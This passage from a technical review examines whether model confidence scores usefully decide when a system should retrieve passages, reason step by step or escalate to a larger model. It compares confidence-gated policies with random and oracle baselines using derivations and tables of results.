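On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all twelve models scored below zero, and their expected calibration errors ranged from 49.0% to 84.2%. On MedQA, where the models choose from listed answers to medical questions, the large models scored above zero. GPT-4o solved 11.7% of mathematics competition problems and scored −5.06 on them. A model with that accuracy would get roughly this score by claiming 99.9% confidence in every answer. Recalibration improved the scores, as did asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each. These results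 cover only the models' stated confidence, and their token probabilities might have been more reliable.

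## Deciding whether to look a fact up

When a model's confidence in its answer is low, a system can look the fact up instead of declining to answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents, adds the passages it finds to the prompt and has the model answer again. The passages can supply a fact the model lacks, but they can also lead it to change a correct answer, and finding and reading them takes time. Many systems therefore retrieve passages only when the model has low confidence in the answer it gives without them.

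Developers usually compare a system that uses confidence to decide when to look facts up with one that reads five or more passages for every question. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) object in *Know Before You Fetch* that this comparison leaves out other ways to read fewer passages. If one or two passages help nearly as much as five, the system can read only one or two. If it is limited to an average of half a passage per question, it can read one passage for a random half of the questions. Neither policy uses confidence, so using confidence is worthwhile only if it does better than these policies with the same average number of passages.

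### Seven settings

In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the model answered closed-book or after reading one or five passages. Its confidence score, ℓ, was the mean log-probability of the closed-book answer. A confidence policy either kept the closed-book answer when ℓ was above a threshold and read passages otherwise, or used thresholds to choose between one passage and five. A simple policy read the same number of passages for every question or mixed two numbers at random. Both had the same cap on the average number of passages per question. Dong and colleagues chose each policy using four fifths of the questions and scored it on the rest.

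The questions came from TriviaQA and two sets of real search queries, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with about 2,000 from each of the three. The models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode off. In the "pool" settings, the system searched a small set of passages supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer. In the "Wikipedia" settings, it searched 3.5 million passages. An answer counted as right if it contained a reference answer.

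| Questions | Model | Passages from | Accuracy with none | With one | With five | Rescue rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8B | Pool | 0.541 | 0.777 | 0.841 | 0.337 | 0.037 |
| Natural Questions | 8B | Pool | 0.237 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.443 | 0.021 |
| MS MARCO | 8B | Pool | 0.147 | 0.304 | 0.308 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | Wikipedia | 0.541 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.147 | 0.132 |
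| Natural Questions | 8B | Wikipedia | 0.237 | 0.278 | 0.323 | 0.169 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA | 32B | Wikipedia | 0.682 | 0.570 | 0.616 | 0.092 | 0.158 |
| Natural Questions | 32B | Wikipedia | 0.348 | 0.290 | 0.346 | 0.123 | 0.125 |

The rescue rate is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong closed-book but right with five passages. The harm rate is the share it gets right closed-book but wrong with five passages. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, five Wikipedia passages raise accuracy by only 0.014, but they change whether the model is right on more than a quarter of the questions.

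### Rescue, harm and headroom

Suppose first that no budget limits how often the system retrieves. An outcome oracle then outperforms the better of the two fixed policies, always retrieving and never retrieving, by exactly the smaller of the rescue rate and the harm rate.

To prove this, let b be the share of questions the model gets right both ways, r the rescue rate and h the harm rate. The model gets the remaining questions wrong both ways.

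- Never retrieving gets b + h right.
- Always retrieving gets b + r right.
- The oracle gets b + r + h right, because it is right whenever either action is.

The oracle therefore beats the policy of never retrieving by r and the policy of always retrieving by h, so the headroom over the better of the two is min(r, h).

For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, r is 0.147 and h is 0.132, so the headroom is 0.132. The oracle's accuracy is about 0.69, compared with 0.555 for always reading five passages. With pool passages, r is 0.337 and h is 0.037, so the headroom is 0.037. The model and questions are the same in both cases, so its closed-book knowledge is too. The headroom is smaller because pool passages rarely do harm, so always retrieving is almost as good as choosing perfectly when to retrieve.

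Without a budget, a correctness oracle is just as accurate, because it keeps the b + h right answers and adds the r rescues. A perfect estimate of whether the model knows the fact would then capture all the headroom.

### Choosing under a budget

With a cap of half a passage per question, some questions must go without a lookup that would have helped, and choosing the right ones matters even if passages never do harm. Suppose a policy reads one passage for a set S of questions, which make up a share s of the total, and answers the others closed-book. Let D be the benefit of the passage for a question: +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 if the result doesn't change. The policy gains the average of 1_S · D over closed-book answering, where 1_S is 1 for questions in S and 0 for the rest. A random policy with the same number of lookups gains s times the average of D. The difference is

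E[1_S · D] − E[1_S] · E[D] = Cov(1_S, D) = s(1 − s) × (average D inside S − average D outside S).

Choosing lookups by confidence therefore beats choosing them at random only to the extent that passages help more on the selected questions than on the others. On TriviaQA with pool passages, looking up a random half of the questions gives an accuracy of (0.541 + 0.777)/2 = 0.659. Looking up the less confident half instead adds 0.075. Since s(1 − s) is 0.25 when half the questions are looked up, the average benefit of a passage must be about 0.30 higher in the less confident half. The benefit is roughly 0.39 in that half and 0.09 in the other.

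To find out how much a perfect choice would add, Dong and colleagues computed oracles that obey the same budget. Let x_qa be the probability of reading a passages for question q, and Y_a(q) be 1 if the resulting answer is right. With n questions and a cap of B passages, the oracle maximises

(1/n) Σ_q Σ_a x_qa Y_a(q), subject to Σ_a x_qa = 1 for each question and (1/n) Σ_q Σ_a a · x_qa ≤ B.

The published scores show how the oracle uses its budget of half a passage per question on TriviaQA with pools. One passage corrects the answers to about 29.2% of the questions, which uses 0.292 passages per question. The remaining 0.208 is enough to correct another 4.2% with five passages each. The oracle's accuracy is 0.541 + 0.292 + 0.042 = 0.875, so its headroom over the random policy is 0.216.

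The table shows how much better the oracle does than the best simple policy at each budget, and the gain from using confidence, measured on questions that were not used to set the thresholds.

| Setting | Headroom, half a passage | Gain from confidence | Share captured | Headroom, two passages | Gain from confidence | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 0.216 | 0.075 | 0.35 | 0.092 | 0.011 | 0.12 |
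| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 0.236 | 0.054 | 0.23 | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | 0.164 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.085 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 0.171 | 0.037 | 0.21 | 0.166 | 0.051 | 0.30 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 0.175 | 0.029 | 0.17 | 0.143 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.08 | 0.143 | 0.035 | 0.25 |

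At an average of half a passage per question, the confidence policy beat the best simple policy in all seven settings and captured 0.08 to 0.35 of the headroom. At two passages per question, it captured 0.30 and 0.25 of the headroom in two of the Wikipedia settings and very little in the others. With pools, the confidence policy's small gains disappeared when the simple policy could also read two or three passages for every question. On TriviaQA, the confidence policy then scored 0.013 lower than the simple policy.

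The 32B model's gain of 0.035 on Natural Questions depends on how answers are scored. This model writes longer answers when it reads passages, and a longer answer is more likely to contain the reference answer. When Dong and colleagues required an exact match, the gain fell to 0.006. The 8B model's gain on TriviaQA with Wikipedia hardly changed (0.053).

The low shares captured at half a passage understate how well confidence indicates what the model knows, because the outcome oracle also has information about which wrong answers a passage would fix. No estimate of the model's own knowledge could provide that information, so a correctness oracle, which lacks it, is a fairer standard. On Natural Questions with pools, 76.3% of closed-book answers are wrong, and the budget allows lookups for 50% of questions. The budgeted oracles' scores imply that one passage rescues about 40.6% of all questions.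 If the correctness oracle picks at random among the wrong answers, it rescues 0.406 × 0.5/0.763 = 0.266 of all questions and reaches an accuracy of 0.503. That is about 0.077 above the random policy's accuracy of 0.426. Confidence gained 0.054 over the random policy, or 70% of the correctness oracle's gain.

So a better knowledge estimator could add little in that setting, but it could add more on TriviaQA with pools. Only 45.9% of closed-book answers are wrong there, so a correctness oracle can look up all the wrong ones. The oracle's headroom is 0.174, and confidence captured 43% of it.

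### Whether to read and how much to read

Dong and colleagues also measured how well low confidence distinguished questions a model got right only after passages were added (rescues) from those it got right only before (harms). The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.74 for the move from no passage to one. For the move from one passage to five, it was 0.44 to 0.58, mostly indistinguishable from chance.

Closed-book confidence is better at predicting whether a first passage will help than whether four more will. A first passage can help only when the closed-book answer is wrong, and harm only when it is right. So among the questions where the passage makes a difference, predicting whether it helps or harms is the same task as predicting whether the closed-book answer is wrong or right. But whether four more passages help depends on whether the answer with one passage was wrong and on what the other four contain,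 and closed-book confidence carries little information about either.

This explains the weak results for pools at two passages per question. On Natural Questions, an oracle that decides only when to skip retrieval has a headroom of 0.017, while one that decides only between one passage and five has a headroom of 0.088. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from choosing between one passage and five, which confidence can't inform. On Wikipedia, where retrieved passages turn many right answers into wrong ones, the oracle that decides only when to skip retrieval has a headroom of 0.092 to 0.141.

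Similarity scores from the search engine did better than confidence on the choice between one passage and five in two settings, with AUROCs of 0.69 on Natural Questions and 0.61 on MS MARCO, both with pools. On Wikipedia, they also predicted whether the first passage would help about as well as confidence did (0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.68 to 0.74). Dong and colleagues point out that these scores exist only after a search, so they can't be used to skip it. However, they count only 18 milliseconds for a one-passage search. A system could search first and use the scores to decide whether the model should read the passage, though they did not test this. When the model did read the passage, the system would also avoid a closed-book pass.

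### The time the closed-book answer takes

Counting passages leaves out the time a system spends writing closed-book answers that it discards when it retrieves. Let P be the time to write a closed-book answer and R the time to retrieve and read. A policy that skips retrieval for a share s of questions takes P + (1 − s)R per question on average, assuming retrieval and reading would have taken as long for the skipped questions as for the others. This is faster than always retrieving only when s is greater than P/R.

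On an H100 GPU, the 8B model took about 107 milliseconds for a closed-book answer on TriviaQA. Retrieving and reading took 132 milliseconds with one Wikipedia passage and 201 with five. The policy must therefore skip retrieval on 81% of questions to be faster than always reading one passage, and on 53% to be faster than always reading five. The closed-book pass takes almost as long as an answer with one passage because generating tokens takes most of the time, and prompt length matters much less.

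Dong and colleagues then compared using confidence with the best simple policy that takes the same time. The right-hand columns show the gain or loss from using confidence at each passage cap.

| Setting | Closed-book pass (ms) | One passage (ms) | Five passages (ms) | Gain in equal time, cap of half | Gain in equal time, cap of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 107 | 146 | 276 | −0.061 | −0.030 |
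| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 141 | 166 | 259 | −0.162 | −0.033 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | 185 | 196 | 275 | −0.062 | −0.004 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 107 | 132 | 201 | +0.031 | +0.044 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 141 | 166 | 240 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 394 | 502 | 795 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 645 | 671 | 1,037 | +0.011 | +0.032 |

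When the policies are compared at equal time, four of the seven gains at half a passage per question become losses. On TriviaQA with pools, the confidence policy takes 107 milliseconds for every question and another 146 for half of them, or about 180 on average, and its accuracy is 0.734. Reading one passage for every question takes 146 milliseconds and gives an accuracy of 0.777. Using the remaining 34 milliseconds to read five passages for about a quarter of the questions raises that to 0.794.

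A perfect estimator could still do better than the simple policy. A correctness oracle that ran the closed-book pass and then looked up only the wrong answers would take about 174 milliseconds and reach 0.833, compared with roughly 0.79 for the simple policy in the same time. So the loss comes partly from the quality of the confidence score and partly from the time the extra pass takes.

Gains remain in three Wikipedia settings, where the policy skips retrieval for 60% to 86% of questions at a cap of two. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, the policy reaches an accuracy of about 0.60, compared with 0.555 when the model reads five passages for every question, and it takes less time. These times were measured on standard research software, one question at a time. Systems that process questions in batches or reuse part of the computation would spend less time on the closed-book pass.

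### What small and large headroom can show

Headroom is more useful for rejecting a new estimator than for justifying one. Any policy assigns an action to each question, and the oracle's assignment is the best possible. On Natural Questions with pools and a cap of two, an oracle that can only skip retrieval gains 0.017, so no estimator can gain more from that decision on the same questions. A developer can measure headroom before building an estimator by running each action on a labelled sample and counting rescues and harms. With 400 questions, a harm rate of 0.037 has a standard error of about 0.009.

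The rejection applies only to the budget, actions and search engine used in the measurement. On TriviaQA with pools, headroom is 0.037 without a budget but 0.216 with a budget of half a passage per question. Headroom also measures only accuracy, and an estimator that doesn't improve accuracy may still avoid many lookups.

The oracle picks the better outcome after seeing both, so even a large headroom may be out of an estimator's reach. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right without passages and an independent 50% chance with them, on every question. The rescue and harm rates are both 0.25. The oracle is right 75% of the time, so its headroom is 0.25, but no estimator can beat 50% on average, because the odds are the same for every question and which action succeeds is random.

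Dong and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable token, which removes this kind of randomness, but the effect of a distracting passage may still be hard to predict. In the Wikipedia settings with two passages per question, the 8B and 32B models had the same headroom on Natural Questions, 0.143, but confidence captured 0.04 of it for one model and 0.25 for the other.

In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) asked three newer commercial models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, for an answer and a stated confidence, and retrieved five passages when the confidence was below a threshold. They could not use token probabilities because the services didn't supply them. Over 3,000 questions per model, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.401 without retrieval, 0.467 with retrieval for every question and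 0.483 with the confidence threshold. An oracle that chose the better of the first two results for each question scored 0.523. Using confidence therefore seems to have gained 0.016 over always retrieving, compared with the oracle's 0.056, though randomness probably affected the results.

But the threshold sent 98.5% of GPT-5.5's questions to retrieval, and that model's average gain over always retrieving was also 0.016. On the 500 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, it retrieved every time and still gained 0.015. Choosing when to retrieve can't explain that gain, so part of the difference must come from something else, such as random variation between runs. GPT-5.5's service did not let the researchers set the temperature to 0. Random variation also inflates the oracle's score, because the oracle takes the better of two runs even when they differ only by chance.

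Another test by Sah and colleagues gives better evidence that stated confidence is informative. Confidence predicted whether retrieval would improve the score, with an AUROC of 0.628, a modest but real signal. The confidence threshold reduced the number of passages by 20.4%, but the extra pass raised total token use by 28.2%.

### A case with no headroom

In one example from knowledge editing, the headroom is exactly zero. Some editing systems store corrected facts in a separate memory instead of changing the model's parameters. For each question, such a system must determine whether a stored correction applies or the model should answer from its own knowledge. Researchers have built classifiers for this decision and tested them on standard sets of edited facts.

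In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) measured how much a scope classifier could improve accuracy. Singh's system, INLAY, could recite a stored correction, reason over retrieved evidence or ignore both. Singh ran every available action on 1,689 questions from three datasets, each in three formats. A fixed rule, which recited the correction where possible and otherwise reasoned over the evidence, was right 78.74% of the time. An oracle that chose the best action for each question scored exactly the same in all nine combinations of dataset and format.

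The reason is that researchers built each test question to ask for the corrected fact, so ignoring the correction is wrong by design. Ignoring it led to a right answer on only 19 questions, and on each of those another action also worked. Applying the correction therefore did no harm that a classifier could have avoided.

Before measuring this, Singh had trained a component to predict whether the retrieved correction was the right one. It reached an AUROC of 0.956 on a dataset left out of its training and raised accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the nine combinations. Both results were real, but the gain was measured against fixed thresholds that often misfired and lowered accuracy. The component helped mostly by suppressing those misfires, and the fixed rule did equally well without training. Even a very accurate estimator with a large measured gain can add nothing over a better baseline.

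Singh then removed the relevant correction from the memory for half of the questions, so that ignoring the memory was sometimes right. The headroom rose from 0 to 0.042, nearly all of it on the questions whose correction was missing. This test is artificial and does not measure how often real users ask about facts that no one has edited.

### A comparison of 35 methods

Before these studies, *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 general confidence measures with 8 systems designed to decide when to retrieve. It used Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia passages and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions in the first three datasets in the table need one fact, and those in the last three require combining several. The numbers in parentheses are searches per question.

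| Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve once | Best confidence measure | Best dedicated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.512 (0.81) | 0.496 (0.98) |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.318 (0.96) | 0.298 (2.14) |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.662 (0.28) | 0.666 (2.06) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.384 (0.98) | 0.456 (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.414 (0.99) | 0.438 (3.45) |
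| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.104 (0.99) | 0.140 (3.63) |

On questions that need one fact, the confidence measures matched the dedicated systems, beat them, or came within 0.004 of them, and made fewer searches. The dedicated systems did better on questions that combine several facts, but apparently not because they judged the model's knowledge better. DRAGIN, the best of them on 2WikiMultiHopQA, had an AUROC of only 0.46 for telling whether the model could answer closed-book. It probably did better because it had more actions available. It made nearly three searches per question, whereas the confidence measures chose between one search and none.

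The best confidence measure changed accuracy by between −0.002 and +0.026 compared with the better of the two fixed policies. The sampling error on each score is about 0.02 for most datasets, and picking the best of 27 measures for each dataset overstates how well a measure chosen in advance would do. Only TriviaQA showed a clear practical benefit, with the system searching for just 28% of the questions and doing slightly better than with either fixed policy. On SQuAD and the three datasets whose questions combine facts, the confidence measures led the system to search almost every time.

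The reported call counts also make some measures look more efficient than they are. Lexical similarity, one of the best measures, samples several answers and checks how much they resemble one another. Its reported 1.6 model calls per question on Natural Questions include one closed-book answer and a second answer for the 58% of questions sent to retrieval, but not the extra samples. Mean token entropy, which needs no extra samples, had a similar AUROC on Natural Questions (0.62, compared with 0.63) and a higher one on SQuAD (0.74, compared with 0.67).

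Moskvoretskii and colleagues also included an "ideal" system that searches exactly when retrieval is needed, and report that existing methods do worse on both accuracy and number of searches. The system seems to be a correctness oracle, because on MuSiQue it searches for 89% of questions, the same share that the model gets wrong closed-book. Most of those searches don't lead to a correct answer, since retrieving for every MuSiQue question lowers accuracy from 0.106 to 0.100. An outcome oracle would search far less often, because retrieval can correct at most the 10% of questions that the model gets right with passages.

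SeaKR, one of the dedicated systems, uses the model's hidden states to estimate what the model knows. It had the highest AUROC of the methods shown on questions that need one fact, up to 0.78 on TriviaQA, but its AUROC on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 0.37, which is worse than chance. It made about ten to fifteen model calls per question, and its accuracy on Natural Questions was lower than without retrieval.

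### Calibration and the value of another search

A system that can search several times must decide after each search whether to stop. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested whether calibrating the model's stated confidence improves this decision. For each of 2,457 questions, Chhikara fixed a sequence of three batches of passages and recorded the model's answer and confidence before the first batch and after each one. Two controllers then used these recordings to decide when to stop, one based on the raw confidence and the other on a calibrated version, so any difference between them came only from the calibration.

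Both controllers gave the answer if confidence was at least 0.7, and otherwise took the next batch. If confidence was still below 0.7 after three batches, they gave no answer. Chhikara fitted the calibration curve on separate questions, using only answers the model gave before seeing any passages.

Calibration made the controllers much more cautious, so they searched more and answered fewer questions. Across three models and two datasets, accuracy on the questions they answered rose by 16 to 41 percentage points. The share of all questions answered correctly rose by 4 to 15 points on HotpotQA but fell by 3 to 17 on MuSiQue. The most extreme case was Mistral Small 4 on MuSiQue, where the share of questions answered dropped from 99.7% to 7.3% and searches per question rose from 0.26 to 2.92. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 15.9% to 45.5%, but the share of all questions answered correctly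 fell from 15.9% to 3.3%.

The curve also stopped improving calibration as the evidence accumulated. Before any search, it reduced Mistral's expected calibration error from 44.2 to 2.5 percentage points. After three batches of passages, it raised the error from 15.4 to 23.0, and the other two models showed the same reversal. The passages had made the answers more accurate, but the curve still corrected for the overconfidence of a model without them.

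Even confidence that stayed calibrated would not be enough to decide whether to search again. If an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, calibrated confidence is 0.3 whether another search would raise that chance to 0.8 or leave it unchanged. Chhikara therefore recommends a separate estimate of what another search would add. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a system that fits separate estimates of whether the evidence is sufficient and of the value of retrieving more.

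On Chhikara's recordings, though, such an estimate could add little accuracy over always taking the next batch. Averaged over the three models, another batch turned a wrong answer into a right one in 17.7% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 3.6%. A perfect choice at each step would prevent only the second kind of change, so it would gain only 3.6 percentage points over always continuing. Every model gave the most correct answers on both datasets after taking all three batches, so the main benefit of a better estimate would be fewer searches. Results from a live search engine would probably turn more right answers into wrong ones, because Chhikara built the batches from passages known to support the answer, mixed with distractors.

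## Deciding whether to reason longer or ask a larger model

When confidence in an answer is low, a system can also have the same model reason step by step or pass the question to a larger model. As with retrieval, this corrects some wrong answers but also replaces some right answers with wrong ones. However, a direct answer takes only a few tokens and a chain of reasoning takes hundreds, so the time spent on a discarded first answer matters much less when the alternative is reasoning than when it is retrieval.

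### Reasoning only when the direct answer looks doubtful

In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested three open models that can answer with or without reasoning. Each model first answered directly, and if its confidence was below a threshold, it answered again with reasoning. The four confidence scores were stated confidence, P(True), the top-two margin and perplexity. Perplexity is exp(−ℓ), so it ranks answers exactly as the mean log-probability ℓ does. The tests used about 10,000 questions from seven datasets on common sense, general knowledge, science, arithmetic and logic.

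To imitate real use, they set each threshold on a random tenth of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times. They chose the threshold that used the least reasoning while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of always reasoning. Their correctness oracle uses reasoning exactly when the direct answer is wrong. The table shows the score that avoided the most reasoning on each model.

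| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always direct | 54.1% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Best confidence score | Margin | P(True) | P(True) |
| Accuracy with that score | 79.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Questions sent to reasoning | 68.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Tokens saved per question | 65 | 171 | 87 |
| Accuracy of the oracle | 85.0% | 87.9% | 83.8% |
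| Questions the oracle sends to reasoning | 45.9% | 32.2% | 42.2% |
| Tokens the oracle saves per question | 187 | 447 | 564 |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that using confidence to decide when to reason cuts reasoning by 25% to 30% in realistic settings while preserving accuracy. That roughly fits the two larger models, but Qwen3-8B could skip reasoning on only 9% of questions. They also report that the oracle saves more than 500 tokens per question, but their results show savings that large only for Qwen3-8B. On all three models, the oracle was 4 to 5 points more accurate than always reasoning.

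GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 13% of the tokens it would have saved by always answering directly. The questions it skipped were probably easy ones that needed little reasoning anyway.

A fairer baseline for confidence is a random policy that reasons on the same share of questions. Its accuracy, calculated from the table, would be 71.7% for GPT-OSS-20B, 79.6% for Qwen3-32B and 77.1% for Qwen3-8B. Using confidence to choose the questions gained 7.4, 3.2 and 1.3 points over random choice, respectively. The oracle gained 13.3, 8.3 and 6.7 points, so confidence achieved 56%, 38% and 19% of the oracle's gain.

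No score worked on every model. The margin and perplexity saved the most on GPT-OSS-20B, but on both Qwen models their thresholds sent every question to reasoning. P(True) was the best score on the Qwen models but often did worse than random choice on GPT-OSS-20B. Stated confidence saved almost nothing on any model. A developer would therefore need labelled questions to choose a score, even though computing the scores requires no labels.

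The results also depended on the type of question. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of knowledge questions, the two larger models could match the accuracy of always reasoning with 30% to 50% fewer tokens, if the threshold was chosen using all the scores. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, most direct answers were wrong, so little reasoning could be skipped. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the oracle could reduce reasoning, but the confidence scores didn't separate right direct answers from wrong ones.

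### What the oracle wastes and where it is lucky

As with retrieval, a correctness oracle triggers extra work on some questions that the model still gets wrong. GPT-OSS-20B answered 15.0% of all questions wrong both with and without reasoning, compared with 12.1% for Qwen3-32B and 16.2% for Qwen3-8B. Between 33% and 38% of the oracle's reasoning is therefore wasted. An outcome oracle would reach the same accuracy by reasoning on about 31%, 20% and 26% of questions, respectively, so the published token savings understate what perfect information could achieve.

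The oracle's accuracy is probably too high a target. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled answers at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, so the oracle sometimes gains by keeping a direct answer that was right by luck. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) estimate the size of this effect in another setting, where an oracle chose between five training runs of one vision-language model for each problem. The oracle had an apparent advantage of 0.113, and sampling noise could reproduce 0.096 of it.

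A system can also make this decision partway through the reasoning. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes pausing a model at intermediate points to ask for its current answer and measure its confidence. The average benefit of further reasoning fell sharply as confidence rose, but models often kept reasoning after they were confident. Training a model to predict its own confidence at these points made its reasoning substantially shorter, even without an explicit reward for brevity.

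Models can answer directly less often when accuracy requirements are strict. *ThinkJev* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3.5 models in which a direct answer was accepted only if the model's confidence passed a threshold set for a target error rate. The error rate stayed below the target whenever any direct answers passed, but at the strictest targets none of the smaller models' direct answers did.

### Log-probability against trained routers

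Nguyen's comparison of log-probability with a trained classifier, described earlier, was a study of routing, in which a cheap local model answers most questions and the system sends the rest to a large cloud model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5. Log-probability did about as well as the classifier or better on MMLU-Pro, and much better on TriviaQA.

More labels didn't help the classifier much. Its AUROC on MMLU-Pro varied widely with 25 to 100 training questions and showed no clear improvement beyond about 250. It exceeded the log-probability for Llama with 100 and 250 questions (0.692 and 0.681, compared with 0.650), although Nguyen writes that it never did, but not consistently enough to suggest a real advantage. Averaging the log-probability with weaker confidence scores was worse than using the log-probability alone. For Qwen, the average of all the scores had an AUROC of 0.523, compared with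 0.714 for the log-probability.

These results don't extend to estimators that use the model's hidden states. The grading was also noisy. The rule that extracts the chosen letter failed on 74% to 97% of MMLU-Pro answers, depending on the model, so an AI judge had to grade those. Nguyen estimates that each AUROC could be off by about 0.05.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests that the classifier's weakness comes partly from seeing only the question. It compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Most of the routers choose a model from the question alone. The five best methods differed by 0.22 percentage points on average, and looking up the most similar training questions worked about as well as any elaborate method. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an outcome oracle that picks a model with a right answer whenever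 one exists.

Lu and colleagues then expanded one training set from about 23,000 to 302,000 questions, used larger networks to read the questions, and fine-tuned those networks. These changes raised the accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points on average. The routers mostly learned which models were good overall, and did badly on questions that only a few models could answer. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's attempt at the question. The log-probability already provides this kind of information, because it comes from the model's own answer.

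*LLMRouterBench* (2026), which compares routers across 33 models and 21 datasets, also found that most routers perform alike. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes its averages: 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for the outcome oracle. It also warns that such a gap doesn't prove that a rule applied before the models answer could close it.

The warning matters because lucky guesses can inflate the oracle's score. If nine models guess independently on a four-option question, at least one is right 92% of the time, and the oracle gets credit for picking it. To test whether random sampling explained their gap, Lu and colleagues labelled each model according to the majority of ten answers. The oracle's accuracy on one benchmark fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of the gap. That rules out sampling noise as the main cause, but a model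 that always makes the same lucky guess would still raise the oracle's score.

### The gain over random escalation

AUROC doesn't measure how many more questions a system gets right by sending some to a larger model. Nguyen also reports accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over the three local models, when the questions they answer least confidently go to the cloud model. The local models got 35.8% right and the cloud model 78.7%, so sending a random share k of questions to the cloud would give an accuracy of 35.8 + 42.9k percent. The three right-hand columns are calculated from these figures and do not appear in Nguyen's paper.

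| Questions escalated | Accuracy using log-probability | Accuracy of random escalation | Gain in points | Correctness oracle's gain, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% | 4.0 | 8.6 |

The oracle column assumes that the cloud model correctly answers every question the local model gets right. If it gets some of those wrong, then its 78.7% accuracy means it corrects more of the local model's errors, and the oracle's gain is larger. Log-probability therefore achieved at most 19% of the oracle's gain when the system escalated 20% of questions, and at most 46% when it escalated 80%.

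Nguyen describes the last row as preserving 94% of the cloud model's accuracy, but random escalation would preserve 89%. The smallest gain is also uncertain. The three local accuracies given elsewhere in the paper average 36.8%, and the gains measured from that figure would be 0.1, 2.2, 3.2 and 3.8 points.

### Why a decent AUROC can yield a small gain

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula that connects AUROC to the gain over random escalation. Rank the questions by the small model's confidence and scale the rank R to run from 0 to 1. Let U be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, with mean π. The average rank of the right answers exceeds that of the wrong ones by exactly AUROC − ½, and so

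Cov(R, U) = π(1 − π)(AUROC − ½).

Now average over every possible escalation rate from 0 to 1. The system escalates a question with rank R at a share 1 − R of these rates, while random escalation sends every question at the same average rate of one half. Escalating changes the result from U_small to U_large, so the average gain over random escalation is Cov(R, U_small) − Cov(R, U_large), or

π_S(1 − π_S)(A_S − ½) − π_L(1 − π_L)(A_L − ½).

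Here π_S and π_L are the accuracies of the small and large models. A_S is the AUROC of the small model's confidence score for predicting whether its own answers are right, and A_L is the AUROC of the same score for predicting whether the large model's answers will be right.

For Nguyen's local models on MMLU-Pro, π_S(1 − π_S) is 0.230 and the average AUROC is 0.681, so the small-model term is 0.042. Even if the score carried no information about the cloud model, the average gain would be only 4.2 points. An AUROC of 1 would raise the term to 0.115, and the term can never exceed 0.125.

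The table implies an average gain of about 2.3 points, so the large-model term must subtract roughly 1.9, which corresponds to an A_L of about 0.6. The local model's confidence therefore also partly predicts which questions the cloud model gets right. Many of the questions the local model would escalate first are hard for both models.

Bouchard tested this effect with artificial confidence scores for eight models on five benchmarks. Every score had an AUROC of 0.90 for its own model's answers. When the score reflected only whether that model was right, the average gain over random escalation was 3.2 to 5.7 points. Bouchard then mixed in the difficulty of the question, measured by how many of the other seven models got it wrong, and kept the AUROC at 0.90. When difficulty had as much weight as the construction allowed, the gain fell to between −1.8 and 2.0 points, and on three of the five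 benchmarks using the score was slightly worse than escalating at random.

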